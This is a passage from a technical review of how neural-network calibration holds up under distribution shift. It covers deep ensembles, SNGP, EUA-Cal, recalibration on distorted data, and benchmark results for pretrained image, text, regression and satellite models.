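
The result has limits that matter for such a trigger. It was most consistent for naturally collected test sets, whose images resemble the training images. Under synthetic corruption, some ensembles were noticeably more diverse at matched uncertainty, such as those of a 169-layer network under the strongest Gaussian noise, but the increases varied between networks and corruptions. The comparison also does not test whether diversity helps predict which answers are wrong, and it covers only classifiers. For continuous outputs such as joint angles, the members' predicted variances need not increase for inputs far from the training data, so disagreement between their means may be more informative.

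Because $u$ is an average over several networks, one network's uncertainty is a noisier version of it. The match therefore does not show that a single network of the same size would detect shift equally well.

### Diversity improves the score

Disagreement still has a definite benefit. With the Brier score summed over classes, the ensemble's score is

$$\text{BS}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{BS}(p_m) - \sum_{i=1}^{C}\text{Var}_m\bigl[p_{m,i}\bigr],$$

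whatever the true label is. In the example above, if the first class is correct, the members predicting (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.6) score 0 and 0.72, an average of 0.36. Their averaged prediction scores 0.18, and the improvement of 0.18 is exactly the diversity. This holds under any shift. It is also consistent with the poor results of the small BatchEnsemble described earlier, whose members barely disagreed.

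The identity compares an ensemble with its own members, so it cannot show whether a larger single network would do as well. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four 18-layer networks with one wider 18-layer network of similar accuracy. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. Ensembling and widening also helped on largely the same images, with a correlation between their per-image gains of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. The researchers found similar agreement between two ensembles, or two single networks, with matching performance.

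### Larger networks under shift

The broader comparison used 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, along with ensembles of four. Earlier work had found that a network's accuracy on familiar images closely predicts its accuracy on shifted ones. A method has effective robustness if its accuracy under shift is higher than this relation predicts, so a network can gain accuracy on both kinds of image without gaining effective robustness.

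Abe and colleagues found that an ensemble did about as well under shift as a single network with the same score on familiar data. This held for accuracy, and broadly for NLL and the Brier score. Ensembles that mixed different architectures had no extra robustness either, and neither did Monte Carlo dropout.

The evidence about calibration is less conclusive. ECE on familiar data correlated little with ECE on shifted data, so Abe and colleagues could not use it to define effective robustness. On CIFAR-10.1, ensembles had somewhat better ECE than single networks with similar ECE on familiar images. The researchers instead used the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. For the ImageNet networks, a linear fit between familiar and shifted data explained 99.5% of the variation in shifted accuracy but only 11% of the variation in this calibration measure. The networks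 fell into two groups, one much better calibrated under shift than the other. Ensembles overlapped with single networks, but the correlation was too weak to rule out a real advantage for ensembles.

### Whether the wider-network results conflict

These results do not necessarily contradict the check by Ovadia and colleagues, in which doubling a network's width brought no gain in accuracy or calibration at medium and high severity. Abe and colleagues selected larger networks that matched an ensemble's performance on familiar data and found that they also matched it under shift, whereas Ovadia and colleagues widened a particular network without first requiring it to match the ensemble.

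Suppose that single networks with 91% accuracy on clean images reach 60% on corrupted ones, and that those with 94% reach 68%. An ensemble that raises clean accuracy from 91% to 94% should then also reach 68% on corrupted images. If doubling the width raises clean accuracy only to 91.3%, the same linear trend predicts about 61% under corruption, a gain too small to notice. Both findings would then be true, because extra width helps under shift to the extent that it helps on familiar data, and the amount depends on the architecture and training.

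This reconciliation works better for accuracy than for calibration. Ovadia and colleagues measured ECE under strong synthetic corruption, where the relation found by Abe and colleagues is weakest. At the highest severities, even the accuracy of single networks can depart from that relation. A larger network could therefore match an ensemble's accuracy on clean images and still be more overconfident on heavily blurred ones.

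There is also a mathematical reason to expect a difference. Averaging can never increase confidence above the members' average:

$$\max_i \bar p_i \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_i p_{m,i}.$$

If three members each give their preferred class 0.9 and one prefers a different class from the other two, the ensemble's confidence is about 0.63 in a two-class problem. Averaging usually also improves accuracy, and both the lower confidence and the higher accuracy reduce overconfidence. Making a single network larger does not guarantee lower confidence, and Guo and colleagues found that larger networks tended to be more overconfident. When the members are already calibrated or underconfident, averaging hurts calibration by making the ensemble more underconfident than its members.

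Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, partly because it is not always easy to train one large network to match an ensemble. Their results remove one argument for the extra computation, that disagreement among members makes ensembles robust in a way single networks cannot be. A fair comparison between an ensemble and a well-trained larger network would give both the same amount of computation and measure their signed calibration error at each severity of shift.

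## Methods designed to stay uncertain away from the data

An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on an input's distance from the decision boundary, the surface where two classes are equally likely. An unfamiliar input far from that boundary therefore gets high confidence. Distance-aware methods make a single network's uncertainty also depend on the input's distance from the training data, which ensembles, dropout and larger networks do not measure.

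The main example is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. SNGP limits the hidden layers' weights and replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process.

### What to predict for an unfamiliar input

The case for SNGP starts from a worst-case argument. Training data can teach a network the right probabilities for familiar inputs, but they leave the labels of unfamiliar inputs completely open. Suppose an opponent may choose those labels to make the network's score as bad as possible. With $K$ classes, the prediction with the best guaranteed Brier score is then

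$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, \text{familiar})\,P(\text{familiar}) + \frac{1}{K}\,P(\text{unfamiliar}).$$

For example, if a ten-class network would have a confidence of 0.95 on an input if it were familiar, but there is only a 60% chance that it is, the network's confidence should be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61. The same formula is optimal for NLL.

This advice is very cautious because it assumes an opponent. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, gives the example of a classifier that was trained to recognize trucks and is shown a pickup truck. Assigning equal probabilities to all classes would then discard useful information.

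To apply the formula, a network needs an estimate of how familiar an input is. The 2020 paper calls a network distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with the input's average squared distance from the training data. Taken literally, this definition fails between clusters. If half the data is at 0 and half at 10, the average squared distance is 50 at either cluster but only 25 at the midpoint, so the network would have to be most certain at the midpoint, where it has no data. The Gaussian process in SNGP compares an input with individual training points, so it can be uncertain between clusters.

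### Feature collapse

A distance-aware last layer receives only the features that the earlier layers compute. If those layers give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, a failure called feature collapse, the last layer cannot distinguish the two inputs.

Suppose a network sorts machine parts by length. Each input consists of a length and a rust measurement, and every part in the training data has zero rust. The network needs only the length, so it may learn to ignore the rust. If it does, it maps a clean part (2, 0) and a badly rusted part (2, 5) to the same feature, 2, even though the inputs are 5 units apart. Any last layer must then give both parts the same prediction with the same uncertainty.

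The MAP estimate treated always-black pixels the same way. Ignoring rust is harmless if rust has no bearing on the type of part, but the training data can't show whether that is true.

Training a Gaussian process together with its features can make feature collapse worse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that the training objective includes a term that decreases as the determinant of the matrix of similarities between training points decreases. For two points with similarity $k$, the determinant is $1 - k^2$, which drops from 0.75 at $k = 0.5$ to 0.02 at $k = 0.99$. Training can therefore lower this term by pushing features together.

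### Limiting the weights

SNGP counters feature collapse by requiring the hidden layers $h$ to preserve distance approximately:

$$L_1\lVert x - x'\rVert \le \lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \le L_2\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

The lower bound prevents the network from mapping different inputs to the same features, and the upper bound prevents tiny changes to an input, such as faint pixel noise, from changing its features much.

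Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$. If $g$ changes by at most $\alpha$ times the distance between two inputs, with $\alpha < 1$, it cannot cancel their difference, and at least $1 - \alpha$ of the distance remains. After $n$ such blocks, the distance is between $L_1 = (1-\alpha)^n$ and $L_2 = (1+\alpha)^n$ times its original value.

Spectral normalisation enforces the limit on $g$. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. At each training step, the algorithm estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen limit $c$, scales the matrix down so that its norm equals $c$. For example, if the norm is 2 and $c$ is 0.9, the algorithm multiplies every weight by 0.45.

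The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. In the rust example, a block with $\alpha = 0.5$ can shrink the distance of 5 to 2.5, and twelve such blocks can shrink it to about 0.001. With $\alpha = 0.1$, at least 1.4 would remain after twelve blocks, but each block could change its input only slightly, which limits what the network can learn. The bound also assumes that the features have as many dimensions as the input, but image classifiers usually compress their input. Liu and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that strictly preserving distances is impossible in such networks and probably undesirable. They tune $c$ on validation data, so the trained network might not satisfy the theorem.

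A penalty on the network's gradients can also impose the two bounds and is easy to add, but it enforces them only loosely. Reversible networks can guarantee the bounds but need considerably more memory and can be difficult to train.

### Turning distance into variance

The Gaussian process layer measures the similarity of two inputs as $k = \exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is the distance between their features. The influence of a training point fades with distance, as in a radial basis function network. The layer also produces a variance, which rises towards a maximum as that influence fades.

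The effect is easiest to see with a single training point and no noise. If the logit there is 4 and the maximum variance is 1, the mean logit elsewhere is $4k$ and the variance is $1 - k^2$. For two classes, the approximation that Kristiadi and colleagues use for averaged confidence gives:

| Feature distance | Similarity | Mean logit | Variance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
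| 1 | 0.61 | 2.43 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

Confidence falls to one half, mostly because the logit shrinks. Even without the variance, confidence at distance 2 would be only 0.63. With the last-layer Laplace approximation, confidence settled at a higher value because the logit kept growing.

SNGP approximates a Gaussian process, because an exact one would need a similarity for every pair of training points, or 2.5 billion numbers for 50,000 images. It passes the network's features through 1,024 cosine functions with fixed random weights, and the dot product of two images' cosine values approximates their similarity. SNGP treats only the output weights on these cosines as uncertain, and a Laplace approximation gives their covariance from one pass through the data at the end of training. Each prediction then needs a single pass through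 the network.

The approximation introduces errors far from the data. With 1,024 random cosines, the calculated similarity between distant points fluctuates around zero by about 0.03 instead of vanishing. In a one-dimensional test by Liu and colleagues, the layer closely followed an exact Gaussian process apart from small periodic ripples.

### SNGP compared with ensembles

The developers tested SNGP on a 28-layer network for CIFAR and, in 2022, a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They also tested each of its two changes separately. The following ECE values are for corrupted images:

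| Method | CIFAR-10, 2020 | CIFAR-10, 2022 | CIFAR-100, 2020 | CIFAR-100, 2022 | ImageNet, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.239 | 0.258 | 0.103 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.178 | 0.150 | 0.272 | 0.268 | 0.074 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.166 | 0.059 | 0.049 |
| SNGP | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.138 | 0.146 | 0.047 |
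| Ensemble of ten SNGPs | – | 0.042 | – | 0.064 | 0.050 |

A single SNGP model came close to an ensemble of ten on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and had much lower ECE on CIFAR-100. These tables pool all the corruptions, so we can't tell from them whether the comparison changes between mild and severe shift. On clean images in the 2022 tests, the ensemble had lower ECE on CIFAR-10 (0.011 against 0.017), while SNGP had lower ECE on CIFAR-100 (0.030 against 0.041).

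On corrupted ImageNet images, SNGP had lower ECE than the ensemble, but the ensemble was more accurate (44.9% against 41.1%) and had better NLL (2.82 against 3.03).

The two sets of results support different explanations of why SNGP works. In the 2020 results, it needed both changes, which fits the argument about feature collapse. In the 2022 results, the Gaussian process layer alone did practically as well on every image dataset. The training setup had also changed, since the single network's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 72.9% to 79.0%. The later version also fits the size of the variance on held-out clean data, which Liu and colleagues note works much like temperature scaling. Their tables contain no temperature-scaled network, so some of the improvement may come from that fitting rather than from the method's use of distance.

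Spectral normalisation mattered more for text. The team trained BERT, a language model, to sort chatbot requests into 150 services and tested it on a mixture of such requests and unrelated ones. ECE was 0.075 with the Gaussian process layer alone and 0.014 with spectral normalisation added, about the same as the ensemble's 0.013.

SNGP's advantage over the ensemble in detecting unfamiliar images depended on how much those images differed from the training images. In the 2022 tests, a random CIFAR-10 image received higher confidence than a random house number 96.0% of the time with SNGP and 94.7% with the ensemble. When the house numbers were replaced with CIFAR-100 images, which are more like CIFAR-10, the ensemble did better, at 91.4% to SNGP's 90.2%.

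SNGP's clearest advantage over an ensemble is speed. In 2020, Liu and colleagues measured 6.25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image for SNGP, compared with 3.91 for the ordinary network and 38.10 for an ensemble of ten. A controller that acts 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds per action, so SNGP would be fast enough, but the ensemble would need to run its members in parallel.

### Independent tests and later use

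Other studies have been less favorable to distance-aware methods in general. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) compared methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty with a single pass through one network. Under gradually increasing shift, their estimates were considerably worse calibrated than those of Bayesian methods that scale to large networks. SNGP was the only single-pass method that consistently improved on the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions.

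The same study found that stronger regularisation against feature collapse did not reliably improve calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs. This may be because these constraints preserve ordinary geometric distance between inputs, which can be a poor measure of how much their content differs. For example, moving a striped pattern sideways by one stripe width changes nearly every pixel but not what the picture shows. A small obstacle on a path may change only a few pixels.

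SNGP's improvement also did not carry over to the small transformers of Mahfoozi and colleagues. But researchers still use the underlying idea. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) applies spectral normalisation to a network that supplies features to a Gaussian process, again to prevent feature collapse.

### Density models on the features

A simpler approach keeps the last layer unchanged and fits a probability density to the features of the training data, for instance one Gaussian per class. An input whose features have low density counts as unfamiliar. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes how feature collapse makes this approach fail too. The rusted part in the earlier example has the same feature as the clean one, so its density is just as high.

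Even without collapse, a density shows only how unusual an input is compared with others. A density of 0.003, for example, does not show whether the network is right 90% or 50% of the time on such inputs. This may explain why *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* found density methods poorly calibrated under shift. SNGP combines the distance with the network's prediction, which a density of the features ignores.

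Distance-aware methods also exist for continuous outputs. *Density-Regression* (2024) defines distance awareness by the distance between an input's features and those of the training data. A method can meet this definition and still fail to flag an unfamiliar input if the network gives it nearly the same features as the training data.

### Changing how the network trains

Randomly distorting the training images can reduce overconfidence without changing the network. Liu and colleagues tested AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each training image. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it reduced a single network's ECE from 0.153 to 0.035, below the ensemble's 0.092, and raised accuracy from 79.0% to 87.5%. SNGP with AugMix had an ECE of 0.026.

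Liu and colleagues attribute part of this success to the corrupted test images being close to the augmented training images. The benefit may be smaller for shifts that do not resemble the augmentations. On CIFAR-100, AugMix alone gave an ECE of 0.131, compared with 0.060 for SNGP without AugMix.

Early Uncertainty Anchored Calibration (EUA-Cal) uses the network's state early in training as a guide. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe that ECE often reaches its minimum well before training ends. Later training improves accuracy slightly but also makes the network more confident about examples it had found ambiguous.

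EUA-Cal saves a copy of the network at this early stage, which is epoch 60 of 200 for CIFAR. It then trains with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{early}} \,\|\, p) + \beta\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $p$ the current prediction and $p_{\text{early}}$ the saved copy's prediction. The third distribution, $q$, depends on how similar the example's early features are to the average features of each class. Xie and colleagues recommend values between 0.1 and 0.3 for $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

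In effect, this gives each training example a softer target. The ordinary loss is lowest when the model gives the correct class a probability of 1. If $p_{\text{early}}$ and $q$ both gave that class 0.7, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.2, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives it 0.914. For an easy example where both gave 0.99, the combined loss is lowest at 0.997.

On clean test images, EUA-Cal reduced the ECE of a 50-layer network from 3.36% to 0.54% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.19% to 1.28% on CIFAR-100, with slightly higher accuracy on both. Xie and colleagues report that on corrupted versions of these images, it had lower ECE than most competing methods at every severity. This comparison did not include a deep ensemble, SNGP or temperature scaling, so the study does not show how EUA-Cal compares with them under shift.

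The team also fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on easy school science questions and tested it on three other sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Test questions | ECE, standard fine-tuning | ECE, EUA-Cal | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science (familiar) | 6.5% | 1.7% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| Harder science | 18.3% | 9.3% | 79.8% | 77.6% |
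| Other science | 6.7% | 2.5% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Common sense | 25.4% | 12.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% |

EUA-Cal roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE) on the harder science and common-sense questions, but the error was still more than five times as high as on familiar ones. On the other science questions, evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output the amount of evidence for each class, had a slightly lower ECE (2.3%) than EUA-Cal.

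EUA-Cal changes only the targets for the training examples and does not constrain the network far from them, so the proofs about ReLU networks still apply. It also barely helped to detect unfamiliar images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary network accepted 60.9% of CIFAR-100 images and the EUA-Cal network accepted 59.9%.

EUA-Cal adds no computation at run time, but its published algorithm runs the early stage before a full training run, which would add about 30% to training on CIFAR. All the evidence for it comes from its developers, who published it in October 2026. An independent test could follow *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), which combined five earlier training methods with ten corrections applied after training and tested them on naturally shifted images.

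### Recalibrating on distorted data

Fitting a temperature for corrupted images normally requires labelled images from the new conditions. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) replaces these with artificially distorted labelled images from the training distribution. It estimates how strong the shift is by comparing the network's outputs on the distorted images with its outputs on unlabelled images from the new conditions.

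In the earlier fog example, the temperature fitted on clean images left the confidence 23 points too high. Suppose labeled blurred images have the same typical gap of 3 between the two logits as the foggy ones, and the network is right on 70% of them. The best temperature for the blurred images is then 3.5, which would give a confidence of 70% in fog, only 5 points too high.

This works only if the artificial distortion and the real shift change the network's outputs in similar ways. If a new kind of floor causes a robot's network to make errors without lowering its confidence, the outputs look like those on clean data. The method then chooses a temperature that is much too low, which leaves the network confident in the errors that a fallback most needs to catch.

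The developers report that the method outperforms comparable ones on corrupted images, sketches and several other shifts. Applying the temperature takes almost no computation, but a reliable estimate of the shift's strength requires a batch of images, so the correction suits a gradual change in lighting better than a single unexpected obstacle.

### Adapting the network during use

Choosing a temperature from unlabelled test images is a mild form of test-time adaptation. Stronger forms change the network itself, for example by recalculating the averages in its batch normalisation layers from recent inputs. Another common approach updates some of the weights to lower the entropy of the predictions, which requires computing gradients while the system is running.

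Lower entropy usually means higher confidence, but that objective doesn't tie the increase to accuracy. If adaptation raised accuracy from 55% to 65% but mean confidence from 75% to 90%, the network would make fewer mistakes and yet be more overconfident. The engineers would also have set the fallback threshold for the uncertainty scores the network produced before adaptation, so the fallback might start less often even where the network still fails.

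## Studies of large pretrained models and naturally occurring shifts

The 2019 benchmark mostly tested networks trained on a single dataset, and most of its shifts were artificial distortions. Many newer systems start from a network pretrained on millions of images or a large body of text. In deployment, their inputs shift when the camera, hospital or country changes. Studies since 2021 have tested whether such networks lose calibration in the same way.

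### Newer image classifiers

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. The families included BiT, a group of large convolutional networks, and two newer designs without convolutions. The Vision Transformer (ViT) processes images with an architecture designed for language, and MLP-Mixer uses only fully connected layers. The study also included CLIP, which learns from images paired with text and can classify ImageNet photographs without training on their labels.

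Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that larger networks tended to be worse calibrated. On clean ImageNet images, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. Within most families, larger models still had slightly higher ECE. For example, the larger of two ViT models had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, compared with 19.4% and 0.010 for the smaller one.

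ECE generally rose with increasing corruption, as in 2019, but more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families. The effect of size also reversed, and larger models kept their calibration better in most families.

The same families also did well on naturally occurring shifts. One test set contained newly collected photographs of the ImageNet classes, and another contained drawings, cartoons and sculptures of them. If no other model had both higher accuracy and lower ECE than a given model on clean ImageNet images, none did on these two sets either. Results were similar on a third set, ImageNet-A, but its photographs were selected to be hard for a 50-layer convolutional network, which probably puts similar networks such as BiT at a disadvantage.

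Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on clean data did not predict good calibration under shift. This is compatible with the result from Minderer and colleagues, who compared different networks rather than ways of correcting the same network. Fitting a temperature can lower ECE on clean images without changing how the network responds to fog, but a different architecture or training procedure can change both.

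More pretraining data did not explain the improvement. When Minderer and colleagues pretrained BiT models on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, more data made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, ECE on clean images was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 for a small model, and 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236 for a larger one. Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture is a major factor. Using a transformer is evidently not enough, though, because the small transformers that Mahfoozi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 alone still lost calibration steadily under corruption.

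### Models that start out underconfident

One family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, sometimes had lower ECE on corrupted images than on clean ones. These models were underconfident on clean images, and shift usually pushes a network towards overconfidence, which partly offset the underconfidence. For example, if a network has a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.80 on clean images, and fog lowers these to 0.66 and 0.68, the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02 because confidence fell by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 12.

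Label smoothing, which mixes a small equal probability for every class into the training targets, produces this kind of underconfidence. In tests by Minderer and colleagues, the amount of smoothing that gave the lowest ECE depended on corruption severity. After they fitted a temperature for each network on clean images, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. A method that looks robust at one severity may therefore just lower confidence at every severity.

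Estimates of ECE also contain a bias that depends on accuracy. In a bin of 100 predictions from a perfectly calibrated network, chance produces an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 4 points if the accuracy is 50%, but under 2 points if it is 95%. So a more accurate network can appear better calibrated than a less accurate one even when it isn't, especially when bins contain few predictions. Among the BiT models, the number of bins determined whether more accurate models had higher or lower ECE. Minderer and colleagues therefore considered accuracy and ECE together and checked their conclusions with the Brier score and NLL.

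They also tested whether small differences in ECE matter when a system can refuse to make a prediction, with a fixed cost for each refusal. One BiT model had an error rate 8 percentage points lower than another, but an ECE 0.009 higher. The more accurate model had the lower total cost unless the system refused more than about 70% of cases.

### Bayesian methods on natural shifts

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, compared Bayesian methods on six datasets from WILDS, a collection built around shifts that occur in real applications:

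| Dataset | Task | Main test condition |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Identify animals in camera-trap photographs | New camera locations |
| FMoW | Identify building and land use from satellite images | Different years, in the region with the lowest accuracy |
| RxRx1 | Identify genetic treatments from images of cells | New experimental batches |
| PovertyMap | Predict household wealth from satellite images | New countries, with urban and rural areas scored separately |
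| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | The demographic group with the lowest accuracy |
| Amazon | Predict star ratings from reviews | New reviewers |

The models for the three image classification tasks were fine-tuned from pretrained convolutional networks. Ensembles were generally more accurate and less overconfident than single models, which supports the 2019 result. When the single models were already fairly well calibrated, averaging them tended to produce an underconfident ensemble.

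Ensembles brought almost no benefit on the two text tasks, for which the researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. They suspect that the ensemble members ended up at nearly the same solution because they all started from the same pretrained weights. However, the members of the image ensembles also shared starting weights, except in their last layers, and those ensembles did help. Training length probably doesn't explain the difference, because the text models received 84,000 updates on CivilComments, close to the 97,000 that the image models received on iWildCam. Both text tasks used the same architecture, so the failure may be specific to DistilBERT.

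The most accurate method was often not the best calibrated. On the text tasks, variational inference was the most accurate, but it was no better calibrated than the MAP estimate and was significantly more overconfident on the Amazon reviews. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights saved at intervals during training, was the least confident method on both text tasks and became underconfident on the reviews. The Laplace approximation was the best calibrated single-model method on iWildCam but tended to be overconfident on the other two image classification tasks.

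Combining methods also had unpredictable effects. A single SWAG model was better calibrated than a MAP estimate, but on the image tasks an ensemble of SWAG models was more overconfident than an ordinary ensemble.

Two of these tests focus on the region or group where accuracy is lowest. A network is likely to look more overconfident there than on the whole test set, because selecting for low accuracy widens the gap between confidence and accuracy. These results help check whether a system performs badly for a particular group, but they do not measure average calibration under shift.

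Seligmann and colleagues found that batch normalisation caused much of the performance loss on Camelyon17, another WILDS dataset, so they gave that dataset less attention. A replaceable part of the network can therefore cause much of the performance loss even under a natural shift.

### Prediction intervals before and after a shift

Robot policies usually output continuous values, so tests of prediction intervals are more relevant to them than ECE. In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) trained networks to predict one number from an image, such as a cell count. They compared five ways of producing a 90% interval, including ensembles of five networks.

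Before testing, they adjusted every method so that its intervals contained 90% of the true values on validation images. For each image, they measured how far the true value lay outside the interval, with a negative distance if it lay inside. They then moved both ends of every interval outwards by the 90th percentile of these distances. If that percentile is 3, for example, an interval from 40 to 50 becomes 37 to 53. Like a fitted temperature, this correction is fixed before the shift and is the same for every input.

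The validation images resembled the training images. On the test images, coverage, meaning the share of true values inside their intervals, was as follows:

| Prediction | Difference between training and test images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | None | About 90% |
| Number of cells | Trained on 50 to 150 cells, tested on 1 to 200 | About 59% for the ensemble of Gaussian networks |
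| Wealth of an area | Different African countries | 82% to 89% |
| Size of a brain tumour | Different brain scans | 82% to 89% |
| Volume of a heart chamber | Trained after contraction, tested before it | 60% to 80% |
| Size of a skin lesion | Trained on Austrian images, tested on Australian ones | At best about 82% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Different hospitals and staining procedures | 55% to 70% for most methods |
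| Area of buildings | Trained on two American cities, tested on rural Europe | At best about 81% |

No method reached 90% on any of the six real-world datasets. Ensembles performed best overall but also became highly overconfident. On the second cell-counting task, disagreement among the Gaussian ensemble's members did not grow enough to compensate for the larger errors.

Average coverage can be much higher than coverage on unfamiliar images. In the second cell-counting task, if the test counts were spread evenly from 1 to 200, about half would lie in the training range. If coverage was still 90% for those images, it must have been only about 27% for the others to give an average of 59%. Gustafsson and colleagues also increased the mismatch between the training and test ranges step by step, and coverage fell as the mismatch grew.

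Conformal prediction, one of the five methods, mathematically guarantees at least 90% coverage if the validation and test cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. This assumption can fail when the test images come from another hospital or country, and conformal prediction also became overconfident on such images.

The researchers tried withholding predictions when an image's features were unusual compared with those of the training images. This worked well relative to the other methods, but the remaining intervals were still overconfident in many cases.

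These shifts vary in how natural they are. Differences between countries and hospitals occur in ordinary use, but training only on contracted hearts and testing only on filled ones would be a deliberate choice. Such a split shows how a method behaves outside the training range, but not how often a hospital would encounter this problem.

### Satellite-image models under cloud

Satellite images are a demanding test for pretrained models because clouds, sensors and landscapes vary widely. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) examined 152 papers on geospatial foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images for use in many tasks. None reported a measure of calibration.

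The team then tested 16 encoders, the parts of networks that turn an image into features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, while the last used random filters as a baseline. They kept each encoder's weights fixed and trained only a small output network for each task. For the four classification tasks, which covered land use and similar categories, this network was a single linear layer, called a probe. For the five tasks that involved labelling individual pixels, for example to outline fields or buildings, it was a small convolutional decoder.

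For the classification tasks, they added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five severities. Cloud covered about 20% of the pixels at severity 1 and the whole image at severity 5. The following ECE values are averages over the four tasks:

| Encoders and corruption | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-trained, cloud | 0.034 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
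| Photograph-trained, cloud | 0.038 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Satellite-trained, noise | 0.034 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Photograph-trained, noise | 0.038 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Satellite-trained, motion blur | 0.034 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Photograph-trained, motion blur | 0.038 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Pretraining on satellite images did not protect the encoders from losing calibration on corrupted satellite images. The satellite-trained encoders had similar accuracy and ECE to the others on clean images, but higher average ECE under every corruption and at every severity. Almost all the encoders became overconfident. Average accuracy over all 16 encoders fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at cloud severity 3 and 15% at severity 5.

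An encoder's calibration rank on clean images barely predicted its rank under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of encoders keeps its order and 0 if as many pairs switch order as keep it. Between clean images and cloud severity 3, τ was 0.07 for ECE, meaning slightly more than half the pairs kept their order, and 0.39 for accuracy, meaning about 70% did. Between severities 3 and 5, τ for ECE was 0.72, so the calibration ranking was fairly stable once the images were cloudy.

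Part of the instability may come from near-ties on clean images. All the clean ECE values lay between 0.020 and 0.064, and three of the four test sets contained only about 1,000 images, so chance could have determined some of the order. This may also explain why the result differs from that of Minderer and colleagues, who used much larger test sets and models that differed more in accuracy.

### Corrections that did not survive the clouds

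Lehmann and colleagues fitted a temperature for each encoder on 400 clean images per task. At cloud severity 3, temperature scaling raised the average ECE of the satellite-trained encoders from 0.400 to 0.403 and that of the photograph-trained encoders from 0.241 to 0.251.

These averages combine increases and decreases. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of one satellite-trained encoder, Prithvi, by 0.066 and raised that of another, DOFA, by 0.043. Swin-Tiny, a transformer trained on photographs, had the highest ECE on clean images and the lowest under cloud, at 0.09. Temperature scaling raised its ECE under cloud by 0.069, probably because Swin-Tiny was underconfident on clean images. Its underconfidence had therefore made it look more robust, although it would still have had the lowest ECE at this severity after scaling.

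Ensembles of five probes lowered average ECE at severity 3 by about 0.04 for satellite-trained encoders and by less than 0.01 for photograph-trained ones. For Prithvi, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at severity 3 but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5.

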